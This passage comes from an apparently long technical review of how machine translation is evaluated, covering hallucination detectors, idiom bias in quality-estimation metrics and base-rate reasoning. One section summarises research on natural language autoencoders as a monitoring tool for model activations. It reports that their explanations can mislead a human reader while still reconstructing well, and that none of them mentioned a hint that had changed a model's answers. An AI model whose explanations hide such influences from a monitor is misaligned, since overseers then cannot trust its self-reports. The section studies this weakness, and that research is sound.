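In this formula, *ε* is the cost of an observation as a fraction of the cost of an experiment, *c* is how many times smaller the observer's budget is, and *b* is the number of bits learned per experiment, which Paradise and colleagues generously set at 1. If an observation costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, an observer with a quarter of the budget will do at most about 0.05 worse on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference is small while translators are still very poor, but it would matter more if they became accurate.

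The calculation doesn't fully answer Yovel and Rechavi's objection, because it assumes the loss without justifying it. If the loss is ShufflEval's, the result means a translator chosen by observation alone will produce text almost as well ordered as the best available. The result doesn't show whether well-ordered text is correct, and a spurious correlation could produce the order. Paradise and colleagues concede that experiments may be better for fine distinctions and for questions about what would happen in other circumstances.

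Behavioural tests also have limits. The bees' response confirms that the dance gave them a location, but a remark about yesterday's dive might produce no visible response. A test of such remarks would have to rely on how they fit the rest of the conversation.

The two sides disagree less about simple signals. Yovel and Rechavi think animals communicate about only a few matters, such as danger and courtship. If so, there may be little meaningful order for ShufflEval to detect. Paradise and colleagues accept that in such cases evaluators may need observations of where the animals are, what they eat and how they behave. So far they have tested ShufflEval only on human and constructed languages.

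### Putting a model's activations into words

Nobody can read a language model's activations either, the long lists of numbers it calculates as it processes text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a system, built at Anthropic, that describes them in English. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, writes a short explanation of an activation. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the numbers from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. The method is a form of round-trip translation, with numbers as the source language.

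The trained systems recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, and the explanations can be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

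But the explanations also contain invented details. One names a particular chronicle, although the text the model was processing mentions only Korean historical records in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring words were also more reliable than those that appeared once. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore advises looking for themes rather than trusting single claims. A reader can check an explanation's claims about the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to verify.

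*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that good reconstruction doesn't make an explanation true. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "reward" and "penalty", and the reconstructor swapped them back. The recovered numbers would be exactly as good as before, but the explanation would mislead a human reader. Translating "tit for tat" into Portuguese and back recovered the phrase in much the same way.

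Denamganaï cites an experiment that shows this problem in practice. Researchers started one system on implausible explanations. After training, it recovered 68 per cent of the variation, almost as much as a normal system's 70 per cent, but a language model rated only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the normal system.

### Right conversation, wrong details

Denamganaï tested whether explanations of a model's activations help a reader tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. The activations came from Qwen2.5-7B processing 96 conversations between people and a chatbot. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts, then wrote up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims. A judge read the explanation but not the conversation, and picked the account that the explanation supported. The score is the share of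 false accounts that the true one beats, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

A judge may be able to spot the true account without any help from the explanation, for instance because all the false ones share a change. To measure this, Denamganaï ran the test again with explanations from other conversations. The result is the shuffled-evidence floor, the score that the judge reaches with irrelevant evidence. The gain is the share of the distance from this floor *f* to a perfect score that the judge covers with the right evidence, where *s* is its score:

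$$\text{gain}=\frac{s-f}{1-f}$$

The last column of the table gives the judge's score on an easier task, in which the wrong accounts were true accounts of other conversations:

| What the judge read | Score against false versions | Floor | Gain | Score against other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 0.970 |
| The explanation | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% | 0.857 |

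The control showed that more than half of the explanation's lead over guessing came from the accounts themselves. Without it, the score of 0.615 would look like a modest success. An evaluator could test a judge of translations the same way, by giving it the source of a different document and seeing how far its scores fall. If they hardly change, the judge is relying on the English.

The score for the conversation itself is near-perfect partly because another judge had already read the conversation and removed any false version that it did not reject. The gap is still very large, and results were similar for a second model, Gemma-3-12B, whose explanations gave the judge a gain of 26 per cent.

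Picking out the right conversation is easier than telling a true account of it from a slightly altered one, because the subject is usually enough. An explanation that mentions trademarks is enough to distinguish a conversation about trademark law from one about baking, even if all its details are wrong. The details have to be right to distinguish a true account from one that replaces "trademark" with "copyright".

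The training does not require such precision, because the reward depends on recovering one activation and not on ruling out false descriptions of it. LaBSE has a similar weakness, since it can reject most wrong translations in its training by their subject. An evaluator who checks only whether an output matches the right document rather than another will therefore miss most small invented details.

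These accounts were all about the conversation, which a judge could have read. Denamganaï also tested whether explanations would mention a hint that had changed the model's answer, an influence that can't be read from the text. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and then again without it. Comparing the answers showed which ones the hint had changed. A simple classifier could partly detect the hint's influence from the activations, with an AUROC of 73 on one set of questions and 72 on the other, but none of the 465 explanations mentioned a hint.

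## Can evaluators tell an invented detail from a free but faithful rendering?

An evaluator who reads both languages can list the words in a translation that have no counterpart in the source. The list doesn't show which of them the translator made up, because good human translators add words too. They may state something the source leaves unsaid if its original readers would have understood it but new readers wouldn't, a practice called explicitation. Vasileva and Sim found that language models also do this, and that a program built to find small inventions can confuse explicitation with invention.

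### What the original readers knew

One of their English sentences warns about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch output makes this North Korea's programme. Another reads "Al's was around the corner", and the Italian output has "il negozio di Al", or Al's shop. Both outputs name something that the English sentence does not. Vasileva and Sim count the first as an invention and the second as good translation, because "shop" helps an Italian reader understand what "Al's" is. Their examples differ in what supports the added words:

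| English source | What the output adds | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" | North Korea | Only an earlier sentence that names the country |
| "a view of the sea" | "Breathtaking" | Nothing |
| "Al's was around the corner" | "Shop" | The English habit of calling a business by its owner's name |
| "NSW government architect" | "New South Wales" in full | Knowledge of Australian abbreviations |
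| "hospital A&E" | "Emergency room" | Knowledge of British abbreviations |
| "Biden's DOJ" | "Department of Justice" in full | The same passage, which gives the full name earlier |

The sentence alone doesn't quite settle either of the first two cases that Vasileva and Sim contrast. "Its" must refer to a country. If the previous sentence named North Korea, the Dutch output only replaced the pronoun with the name it stood for, as translators often do, but if the article is about Iran, the accusation in the output is against the wrong country. "Al's" could be a shop, a bar, or Al's house, so "shop" is right only if the story makes that clear.

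An evaluator can test an added detail by asking whether the original readers, with the whole text in front of them, would have understood it without being told. Translating "a view of the sea" as "a breathtaking view of the sea" fails this test because the original doesn't imply that the view is breathtaking. Expanding "NSW" to "New South Wales" passes because the writer could expect Australians to know the abbreviation. To apply the test, an evaluator needs the surrounding text and some knowledge of the culture it came from. To judge whether the addition was worth making, the evaluator also needs to know the new audience. For example, some Italian readers may know what the DOJ is, while "A&E" confuses even Americans.

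Most of the automatic methods process one sentence at a time and lack this knowledge. "Al's was around the corner" doesn't entail anything about a shop, so an inference model would reject the explicitation along with the invention.

### Looking for words without a link

Vasileva and Sim had no access to the translation model's attention, so they looked for unsupported words with word alignment, which links the words of a translation to the source words they translate. Their aligner, AwesomeAlign, compares embeddings of single words rather than whole sentences. They trained it further on English–Italian sentence pairs, then built a detector with three steps:

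1. Run the aligner on the source and the output.
2. Go through the output from beginning to end and mark every word that has no link to the source.
3. If two or more unlinked words stand next to each other, flag them as an addition.

In the Italian sentence about the architect, the detector flagged "del New South". The aligner had presumably linked "NSW" only to "Wales", which left the other three words without a match in the source.

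This rule never catches a one-word addition. "Breathtaking" is a single word in Italian ("mozzafiato"), and the words around it all have links. Adding "shop" also adds an article ("il negozio"), which makes two words, so the rule can flag a helpful noun and miss an invented adjective.

The detector can also miss longer additions if the aligner makes a false link. For example, it missed "e luminoso" ("and bright"), which an Italian output added to the description of a large colour screen. The aligner may have linked the "e" to an "and" later in the English sentence.

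Flagging single unlinked words would catch "mozzafiato", but it would also flag many correct translations. Suppose the aligner randomly fails to link 5 per cent of the words in a faithful translation. A 20-word sentence then has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one unlinked word, but less than a 5 per cent chance of containing two in a row. Real failures tend to occur together where a phrase translates a single word, so the two-word rule raises more false alarms than it would if failures were random.

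### How well did it find small additions?

The test set was the 197 English–Italian translations with 22 small additions, all produced by language models in 2023. Vasileva and Sim also ran both detectors on 44 translations into French and Dutch, half of which contained longer additions:

| Test | Detector | Additions caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small additions | Alignment | 17 of 22 | 59 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
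| Small additions | Trained QE model | 4 of 22 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Longer additions | Alignment | 21 of 22 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Longer additions | Trained QE model | 8 of 22 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

On the small additions, flagging a translation whenever either detector flagged it gave the same result as using alignment alone, so the QE model's four catches were all among the aligner's 17. Only the aligner caught the other 13, and a 13-to-0 split is very unlikely to be chance, even in a sample this small.

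The exact figures are much less certain. With 22 additions, an observed recall of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.57 to 0.90. The small additions were also all in Italian, for which Vasileva and Sim had specially trained the aligner. They expect alignment to work worse in low-resource languages. On their largest internal test set, with 955 translations, alignment had a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.20, while the QE model had a recall of 0.54 and a precision of 0.98.

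Only 3 of the 59 false alarms were strictly cases of explicitation. Most of the others came from faulty alignment or ordinary differences between the languages. In one, the English says that children "get" 56 toy pieces. The Italian translates "get" as "avranno a disposizione" ("will have at their disposal"), and the aligner didn't link all three Italian words to the English one. On this evidence, a better aligner would remove far more false alarms than a program that recognised explicitation.

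Some of the 59 may not be false alarms. In one example, the English source has the phrase "keeping our fingers crossed" about a film getting into the Cannes festival, and the Italian output adds "e speriamo" ("and we hope"). Vasileva and Sim could not decide whether this should count as an addition. They also derived their labels from translators' comments, so an addition that no translator mentioned would count as correct.

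Explicitation may be more common in newer output. The examples with "shop" and the abbreviations come from translations made in 2025, but Vasileva and Sim have not counted how often explicitation occurs in such translations, and they note that only some models are good at it. They plan to train a model on flagged translations that turn out to be correct, so that it learns to tell these from hallucinations.

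### When the literal version is wrong

Free translation also replaces words, which leaves even a perfect aligner with little to link. The French equivalent of "when pigs fly" is "quand les poules auront des dents", or "when hens have teeth". This translation is faithful even though it replaces the pigs with hens, and a literal French sentence about flying pigs would be a mistake. A score that rewards closeness to the source's wording will rank the literal version higher, the same error that overlap measures made with the paraphrase about the postponed meeting.

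Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, tested how often this happens without a reference. With the help of native speakers, they collected 163 English sentences containing idioms, each with a literal and an idiomatic translation, in nine languages. They joined these into passages of two to five sentences and had 21 systems score both versions. Eleven were trained QE models, and ten were language models with a GEMBA-style prompt.

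Their measure is the average score of the literal translations divided by that of the idiomatic ones. A ratio above 1 means that the system prefers the literal version. (For MetricX, which predicts errors, they inverted the ratio.) The table gives results for six of the systems:

| System | Greek | French | Chinese | Languages with a literal bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi, 2022 version | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 9 of 9 |
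| MetricX-23, largest version | 1.32 | 1.40 | 0.88 | 8 of 9 |
| xCOMET, largest version | 1.13 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 2 of 9 |
| MetricX-24, largest version | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0 of 9 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters | 1.60 | 1.07 | 0.73 | 7 of 9 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0 of 9 |

Only Gemma 4 and the two larger versions of MetricX-24 preferred the idiomatic translations in every language. Size helped, probably because an idiom's meaning can't be worked out from its words and a larger model can memorise more idioms. Training data also mattered. OLMo 3 is about as large as Gemma 4 but was trained on much less non-English text.

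Marmonier and colleagues then used three-sentence passages in which none, one, two or all of the sentences were translated literally. Gemma 4 put the four versions in nearly the right order, with a Kendall's tau between 0.72 and 0.999 depending on the language. The tau for the largest MetricX-24 model ranged from 0.36 to 0.96, so it distinguished the passages with no literal sentences or only literal ones better than the mixed passages.

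The nearly 11,000 scored passages recombine the same few idioms, and seven of the nine languages have only 15 idioms each. All nine languages are also fairly well resourced. The bias was generally strongest in Greek, which has the least text, so it may well be worse in the languages where hallucinations are common.

Other measures also favour literal translations. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), scores based on LaBSE correlated with people's judgements of which of two French translations was more literal. A high cosine similarity may therefore partly reflect literalness, and a low one may come from a free translation rather than an invented detail. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports, from a manual comparison, that automatic metrics tend to score literal translations higher.

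### Slang, poems and allusions

In *Beyond Literal Mapping*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected human scores for 7,530 machine translations between English and Chinese. The sources were social media posts, poems, literary prose, and sentences with idioms or cultural references. Ten systems translated each source, and at least two people with translation degrees scored every output.

On the difficult texts, CometKiwi ranked pairs of systems in the same order as the human scores 51 per cent of the time for Chinese into English and 49 per cent for English into Chinese, about the same as chance. On a standard English–German test, it ranked 98.5 per cent of the pairs correctly. A language model with a GEMBA prompt scored 87 and 91 per cent on the difficult texts.

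Tian and colleagues also built a judge that can look up unfamiliar expressions on the web. Without the search, its combined score (an average of several accuracies and correlations with human judgement) fell from 83.3 to 78.2 for Chinese into English, where many source texts contain historical allusions. For English into Chinese, it fell only from 77.4 to 76.9. The search can supply some of the cultural knowledge needed to recognise explicitation, but not the rest of the story about Al.

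### Do the scores penalise human translators?

None of those 7,530 translations was by a person. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) compared published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with machine versions. GPT-5.4 translated the novels' openings in sections, and it and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed and revised the results. Fifteen keen readers compared the two versions in passages of about 300 words, with two readers for each book. They chose the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons.

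All three automatic measures preferred the machine:

| Measure | Human translation | Machine translation | Correlation with readers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (higher is better) | 0.722 | 0.760 | −0.32 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 5.67 | 5.18 | −0.22 |
| LiTransProQA (higher is better) | 0.920 | 0.996 | −0.12 |

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues present LiTransProQA, a set of questions for a language model, as a remedy for metrics that overrate machine translations of literature. The machine pipeline's near-perfect score on it is unsurprising, because the pipeline had used a modified version of the same questions to revise its drafts.

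One passage from a Polish novel shows what the readers objected to. In the machine version, a man's "legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing", while in the human version his legs "won't do what they're told". The reader who commented on the passage could work out what the machine version meant but found the human one much easier to read.

These readers saw only the English, so their choices can't show which version was more faithful. A translator who writes beautifully may also drop or change things, and a lower QE score could then be justified. Only people who read both languages can judge whether that happened.

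Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, had professional translators rate translations of literary passages against the source texts. The professionals rated the human translation above all the leading machine versions in 94.4 per cent of passages. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge with a GEMBA prompt that asks for errors, did so in at most 9.6 per cent. With three or four machine versions of each passage, random choice would put the human translation first in 20 to 25 per cent of cases, although ties may have lowered the judge's figure. The human translations also followed the grammar of the source least closely. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge favours literal translations and the output of language models.

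That judge was small and is now old, but Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas (2026), in *Creativity Bias*, found a similar problem with GPT-5.2. They used six literary texts in English and Russian, most about 150 words long. Professional literary translators translated them into Dutch or Catalan, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a GPT-4o translation. The translators then marked errors in all the versions, including the unedited machine translation, and praised solutions they thought especially good.

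In total, the professionals marked about 50 errors in the human translations and more than 150 in the machine translations. GPT-5.2 marked almost as many in the human translations (104) as in the machine translations (109). Only 28 per cent of the errors it marked matched one the professionals had marked, and it also marked 15 of the 38 praised solutions as errors. CometKiwi gave the human translations a lower average score than the machine translations in two of the three language pairs.

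The sample is tiny, and the professionals who marked the errors had also produced the human translations, so they may have been lenient. A much larger study suggests that free phrasing by itself does not lower CometKiwi scores much. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, analysed 130,486 paragraphs translated from 106 novels. They measured how closely the grammar of each paragraph resembled that of novels originally written in English, and compared this with the paragraph's CometKiwi score.

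After adjusting for paragraph length, the study found a correlation of −0.08 between naturalness and score. More natural English got slightly lower scores, but naturalness accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. The measure of naturalness uses only sequences of parts of speech, so it doesn't register a replaced idiom. Free translations seem to lose marks mainly for changing content words, which an evaluator also has to check when looking for inventions.

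In one English story, a professional translator rendered "second floor" as "eerste verdieping", which is Dutch for "first floor". GPT-5.2 marked this as an error but accepted the machine's literal "tweede verdieping". The literal translation is one floor too high for a Dutch reader, because the story uses American numbering, which counts the ground floor as the first. An evaluator who didn't know this would take the correct translation for a changed number, one of the most common signs of a hallucination.

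Such cases don't always favour the translator. All three Dutch versions of one text translated "fifteen feet" as five metres, and the judge objected each time. Fifteen feet is about 4.6 metres, so the judge was right if the exact length matters to the story.

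## What should an evaluator conclude when the signals disagree?

Two signals often disagree about a translation because they test different things. Embedding similarity measures how close two sentences are in general meaning, while word alignment identifies single words without a counterpart, so a translation with one invented name can pass the first test and fail the second. Taking a vote or an average would hide the disagreement. An evaluator learns more by asking what kind of fault would produce it and then running a check for that fault.

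| Disagreement | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The output is close to the source in meaning, but some of its words have no link to the source | A small addition, explicitation, or a mistake by the aligner | Read the unlinked words and look for support in the surrounding text |
| The QE score is high, but the output is in the wrong language | The QE model scores meaning and largely ignores the language | Confirm the language with a second program or a speaker, then request a new translation |
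| Independent translators differ, but the round trip returns the original | An ambiguous source, different wording, or one system that makes the same mistake in both directions | Compare the translations claim by claim, then have another system translate the output back |
| The round trip is clean, but an independent reader rejects the output | An idiom translated literally, copied text, or an objection to style | Ask the reader to mark the passage and explain what it means |
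| The output is fluent, but its shuffle test is at chance | Paragraphs invented separately, or a source whose parts have no natural order | See whether the paragraphs share a subject, and test more texts of the same kind |

A pass is weak evidence if the test would also have passed a bad translation. Suppose a similarity check passes 99 per cent of faithful translations and 95 per cent of those with one invented adjective. A pass then barely changes the odds of an invented adjective, multiplying them by 0.95/0.99, or 0.96. If the same check passes only 5 per cent of wholly invented sentences, a pass cuts the odds of a wholly invented sentence to about a twentieth. The high similarity in the first row is therefore good evidence that the sentence is not a complete fabrication, but it does not justify ignoring the unlinked words. For the same reason, an evaluator should usually trust the reader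 in the fourth row on questions of meaning, since copied text and literal idioms tend to survive a round trip.

The language check should come first because it takes little compute and can make the other scores irrelevant. In *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025), the translation model LlaMAX failed to produce valid Turkish for 99.9 per cent of the English sentences. The study removed such outputs with a language identification program before comparing scores. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) rejects an output only if the program is more than 60 per cent confident that the language is wrong. It also searches for words such as "explanation" and "analysis" to catch commentary, which could reject a faithful English translation of a sentence about an analysis.

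A translation can share the source's topic and still be a hallucination. Bansal and colleagues examined hallucinations in Dinka and Kanuri and found that some were completely random, while others stayed on the topic of the source sentence but said something unrelated to it. Such output may look coherent and get a moderate similarity score, so an evaluator needs to check its individual claims.

### From alarm to verdict

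An example of the first disagreement is the English sentence about "its" nuclear and ballistic missile programme, which became North Korea's programme in Dutch. Vasileva and Sim tried LaBSE on small additions like this and found it inadequate. An aligner would probably leave the Dutch words for "of North Korea" unlinked, and two unlinked words in a row are enough to trigger an alarm.

Most such alarms on the Italian test were false, usually because of bad links or ordinary differences between languages. Here the evaluator can rule out both causes by reading the words, because nothing in the English sentence means "North Korea" and Dutch has a word for "its". So the name is either an invention or a replacement for the pronoun.

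A second translator is of limited help. If it writes "its", the sentence evidently works without the name. If it also writes "North Korea", both models may have filled in the name from the same news reports. Translating the Dutch back into English would return the name, which would confirm what the output means but not that the source supports it.

The evaluator can therefore approve the output if the preceding text is about North Korea's programme, but not if it is about another country's. If that text is unavailable, the evaluator can restore the pronoun, which is correct whichever country the writer meant.

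A translation may contain added content even when two detectors flag nothing. One English product description mentions pockets and a waistband and ends with "these are it". The Italian version ends with "questi pantaloni sono perfetti" ("these trousers are perfect"). The translators' comments suggested an addition, but neither the aligner nor the QE model flagged it. The garment could also be shorts or leggings, and the product page would show which it is.

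### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm also has to be weighed against how common hallucinations are. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is a hallucination, and a detector catches 90 per cent of hallucinations and falsely flags 1 per cent of everything else. Among 10,000 outputs there are 10 hallucinations, and the detector flags 9 of them. It also flags about 100 of the other 9,990, so only 9 of about 109 alarms are right, or 8 per cent. In general,

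$$P(\text{hallucination}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

where *π* is the share of outputs that are hallucinations (the base rate), *r* is the detector's recall and *f* is its false alarm rate.

The base rate varies enormously. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, a translation model called ALMA-7B-R translated about half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. The rate ran from 0.01 per cent for German to 0.46 per cent for Chinese. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), people checked five language models' translations between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language of Bangladesh and north-east India. They found hallucinations in about 15 to 17 per cent of outputs with ordinary prompts and 13 to 14 per cent when the prompt included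 guidance on Sylheti. The table applies the same imaginary detector to 100,000 outputs at different rates:

| Base rate | Example | Hallucinations caught | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | English–German news | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | The calculation above | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.46% | English–Chinese news | 414 | 46 | 995 | 29% |
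| 15% | Bangla and Sylheti | 13,500 | 1,500 | 850 | 94% |

The rates in the examples are not strictly comparable. The people who checked the Sylheti translations also counted inconsistent meaning, while the news figures are counts of what BLASER 2.0-QE flagged at a strict threshold. Raising that threshold from 2.5 to 3 on BLASER's five-point scale increased the average rate about eightfold.

A strict threshold can keep most alarms correct even when hallucinations are rare. A native German speaker confirmed serious errors in 87 per cent of the 47 German translations flagged in one half of the test material. That leaves about 6 false alarms in nearly half a million translations, or 1 in 80,000, compared with the 1 in 100 assumed above. But nobody knows how many hallucinations the threshold missed. It probably missed many fluent ones, because between 58 and 86 per cent of the flagged translations,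 depending on the language, were repetitive.

### Blocking, re-translating or asking a person

If 8 per cent of flagged outputs are hallucinations, blocking every flagged output withholds about 11 acceptable translations for each hallucination. That makes sense only if letting a hallucination through is more than 11 times as harmful as withholding an acceptable translation. This may well be true for instructions on a medicine, but it is very unlikely for a hotel review.

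Re-translating is a better first response to a weak alarm, because a false alarm then wastes little more than computing time. When Guerreiro, Voita and Martins replaced flagged German–English translations with new attempts, almost all the translations that had been correct stayed correct. The ALMA study generated 40 alternatives for each flagged sentence and kept the one that LaBSE rated closest to the source. On average, 99.6 per cent of the replacements passed the detector. But the study used the same detector to flag translations and to check their replacements, so a replacement with a small invention could count as a success.

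A different system can help even if it is worse overall. Meta's NLLB model hallucinated nearly 14 times as often as ALMA, yet when it translated the sentences on which ALMA had failed, 96.5 per cent of its translations passed the detector. The two systems evidently tend to fail on different sentences. The advantage was smaller for Chinese, where 13 per cent of NLLB's replacements still failed, compared with about 8 per cent of its translations in general.

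In the example with 10,000 outputs, a bilingual reader would have to check about 109 translations and would find a hallucination in one of every 12. That is manageable, and a second detector can reduce the work. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 89 per cent of the outputs that both flagged would be hallucinations. Real detectors share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. But Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found that several methods usually flagged the same hallucination, whereas when one method flagged a correct translation or another kind of error, the others usually did not. An evaluator could therefore re-translate an output that one detector flags, and if two detectors of different kinds flag it, block it until someone has read it. This would work less well for small additions, which often trigger only one detector or none.

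The best choice is different when hallucination is common. At the rate for Sylheti, the detector would flag 1,435 of 10,000 outputs, nearly all of them correctly. Blocking them would discard few good translations, but retrying with the same model might also fail, because the model may be unable to translate the language. About 1.8 per cent of the outputs that passed would still be hallucinations. For an important text, commissioning a human translation would be better than checking the machine's version sentence by sentence. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues found extremely high rates between some pairs of languages with little or no training data, such as Romanian into Armenian and Afrikaans into Zulu, so knowing each language's rate separately is not enough.

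### Why one threshold doesn't serve all languages

Even with the same base rate, a score can mean different things in different languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tests this by comparing translations with the same number of errors. It uses professional translations of 102 English sentences into nine languages. GPT-4o inserted four kinds of serious errors: additions, omissions, mistranslations and phrases left in English. Native speakers removed the failed attempts. Combining the rest produced translations with one to five errors, so a Sinhala translation with two errors should score about the same as a German one with two.

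The table gives average scores from two QE models for five of the languages. A higher score is better for CometKiwi-23, and a lower one is better for MetricX-23:

| Language | CometKiwi-23, one error | Two errors | Three errors | MetricX-23, one error | Two errors | Three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 60.9 | 48.5 | 38.5 | 1.44 | 2.11 | 2.71 |
| French | 60.8 | 47.5 | 38.1 | 1.97 | 2.83 | 3.85 |
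| Chinese | 66.3 | 55.7 | 46.6 | 1.70 | 2.32 | 3.00 |
| Lao | 61.4 | 52.9 | 46.6 | 2.71 | 3.87 | 4.83 |
| Sinhala | 74.1 | 64.2 | 55.8 | 1.25 | 1.89 | 2.74 |

If an evaluator used CometKiwi-23 with a threshold of 62, the average German translation with one error would fail and the average Sinhala translation with two would pass. On MetricX-23, Lao translations with one error get the same average score as German translations with three. But on CometKiwi-23, Lao scores slightly higher than German with the same number of errors, so a correction worked out for one model can't be used for another.

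The errors are artificial, and a sentence with several of them can look unnatural. But in a smaller comparison of real translations into German and Russian, translations of similar quality also received different scores.

*XQ-MEval* proposes to standardise the scores within each language:

$$z=\frac{\text{score}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *μ* is the average score for the language and *σ* is the standard deviation. For single translations in all nine languages, standardising modestly raised the correlation between CometKiwi-23's ranking and the ranking by number of errors, from 0.38 to 0.40. It removes a difference that affects a whole language, but it can't correct a score that is wrong for one sentence.

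An evaluator could even do harm by taking *μ* and *σ* from a system's ordinary output. *XQ-MEval* calculates them from translations with known numbers of errors, in the same proportions for every language. If half of a system's Kanuri translations were invented, the Kanuri average would be low and an invented translation would look normal. A safer method is to score a few hundred trusted translation pairs in each language and set the threshold so that only about 1 per cent of them fail. The evaluator can then check how many deliberately mismatched pairs pass.

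### Is it a translation, and is it a good one?

A threshold also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to filter the large collections of sentence pairs used to train translation models. They call a pair parallel if both sentences express the same content, regardless of how well the second is written. A pair has high translation quality if the second sentence also renders the first accurately and fluently.

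The distinction helps explain several of the disagreements in the first table. A fully detached output isn't parallel to its source. An output with an invented adjective is still broadly parallel, so it can pass a test of parallelism and fail a test of the second property. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a separate test for each property, with its own threshold for each translation direction, but they did not evaluate the two tests in sequence as a filter.

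For the first property, they compared how well four embedding models found a sentence's translation among the other sentences in a test set. Harrier did best overall, scoring 0.963 on a scale where 1 means the right translation always came first. Jina-v3 had the lowest average, 0.828, but did best in 1,540 of the 6,654 directions. An evaluator should therefore choose both the embedding model and the threshold separately for each direction.

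In one test, nine quality estimation models scored professional translations between about 200 language varieties, in 41,412 directions. These translations should have scored close to 1, but the highest average, from a version of MetricX, was 0.62. In 18 per cent of the directions, even the model with the highest scores averaged less than 0.5. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would probably discard many good human translations in those directions.

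The models' documented language support also mattered, more for the target language than for the source. Qwen3-4B, a small language model used as a judge, gave an average score of 0.65 when its documentation covered only the target language and 0.41 when it covered only the source language. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that a QE model especially needs competence in the target language. The 0.65 is worrying for anyone looking for hallucinations, because a model that may know little of the source language still gave fairly high scores to good text in a language it knew, and it might do the same for a fluent invention.

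The experiment can't test this, because all the translations in it were good. A model that gave every translation full marks would have come first. The same problem limits another finding from the study, that averaging all nine scores gave only 0.46. This was lower than the best models' scores, but that doesn't prove averaging would be worse at rejecting bad translations.

### Does it help to combine the signals?

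Himmi, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation*, tested combined scores on real hallucinations. They gave each detector's score a weight based on where it fell between that detector's lowest and highest scores on other translations, then added the weighted scores. The table shows how many other translations each method falsely flagged when they set it to catch 90 per cent of the hallucinations:

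| Method | German–English collection | HalOmi, well-resourced languages |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 26.9% | 35.0% |
| Log-probability | 59.0% | 28.9% |
| All available detectors combined | 17.1% | 28.9% |

On the German–English translations, the combination was much better than any single detector, and the best pair already brought the rate down to 20.7 per cent. On HalOmi, log-probability alone did as well as the combination by this measure. Both collections contain many translations picked because they looked suspicious, so false alarms should be less frequent in ordinary output. These rates are still far above the 1 per cent in the base-rate calculation.

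The newest of these experiments, *Fact over Fiction*, tested a combination on Sinhala–English. Its dataset has 45,000 examples: 7,500 real sentence pairs and five altered versions of each. A program swapped names, changed numbers, replaced words with their opposites or exchanged subject and object. A translation model also rewrote some of the English sentences with a high degree of randomness. About 12,400 examples were still faithful, including those in which an alteration had failed.

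The study trained its detector on a balanced part of this dataset. On test sentences whose sources the detector had not seen, its labels for single pieces of a sentence had a precision of 0.845 and a recall of 0.837, which give an F1 of 0.841. The study then combined the trained detector with log-probability and LaBSE:

$$E=w_1R+w_2C+w_3(1-\rho)$$

*R* is the share of the sentence that the detector flags, *C* is a measure of low confidence based on log-probability, and *ρ* is based on the LaBSE similarity. The table shows how well different weights separated altered sentences from faithful ones:

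| Detector weight | Log-probability weight | LaBSE weight | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.963 | 97.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.927 | 97.1 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.907 | 96.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.872 | 93.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.871 | 94.4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.963 | 97.9 |

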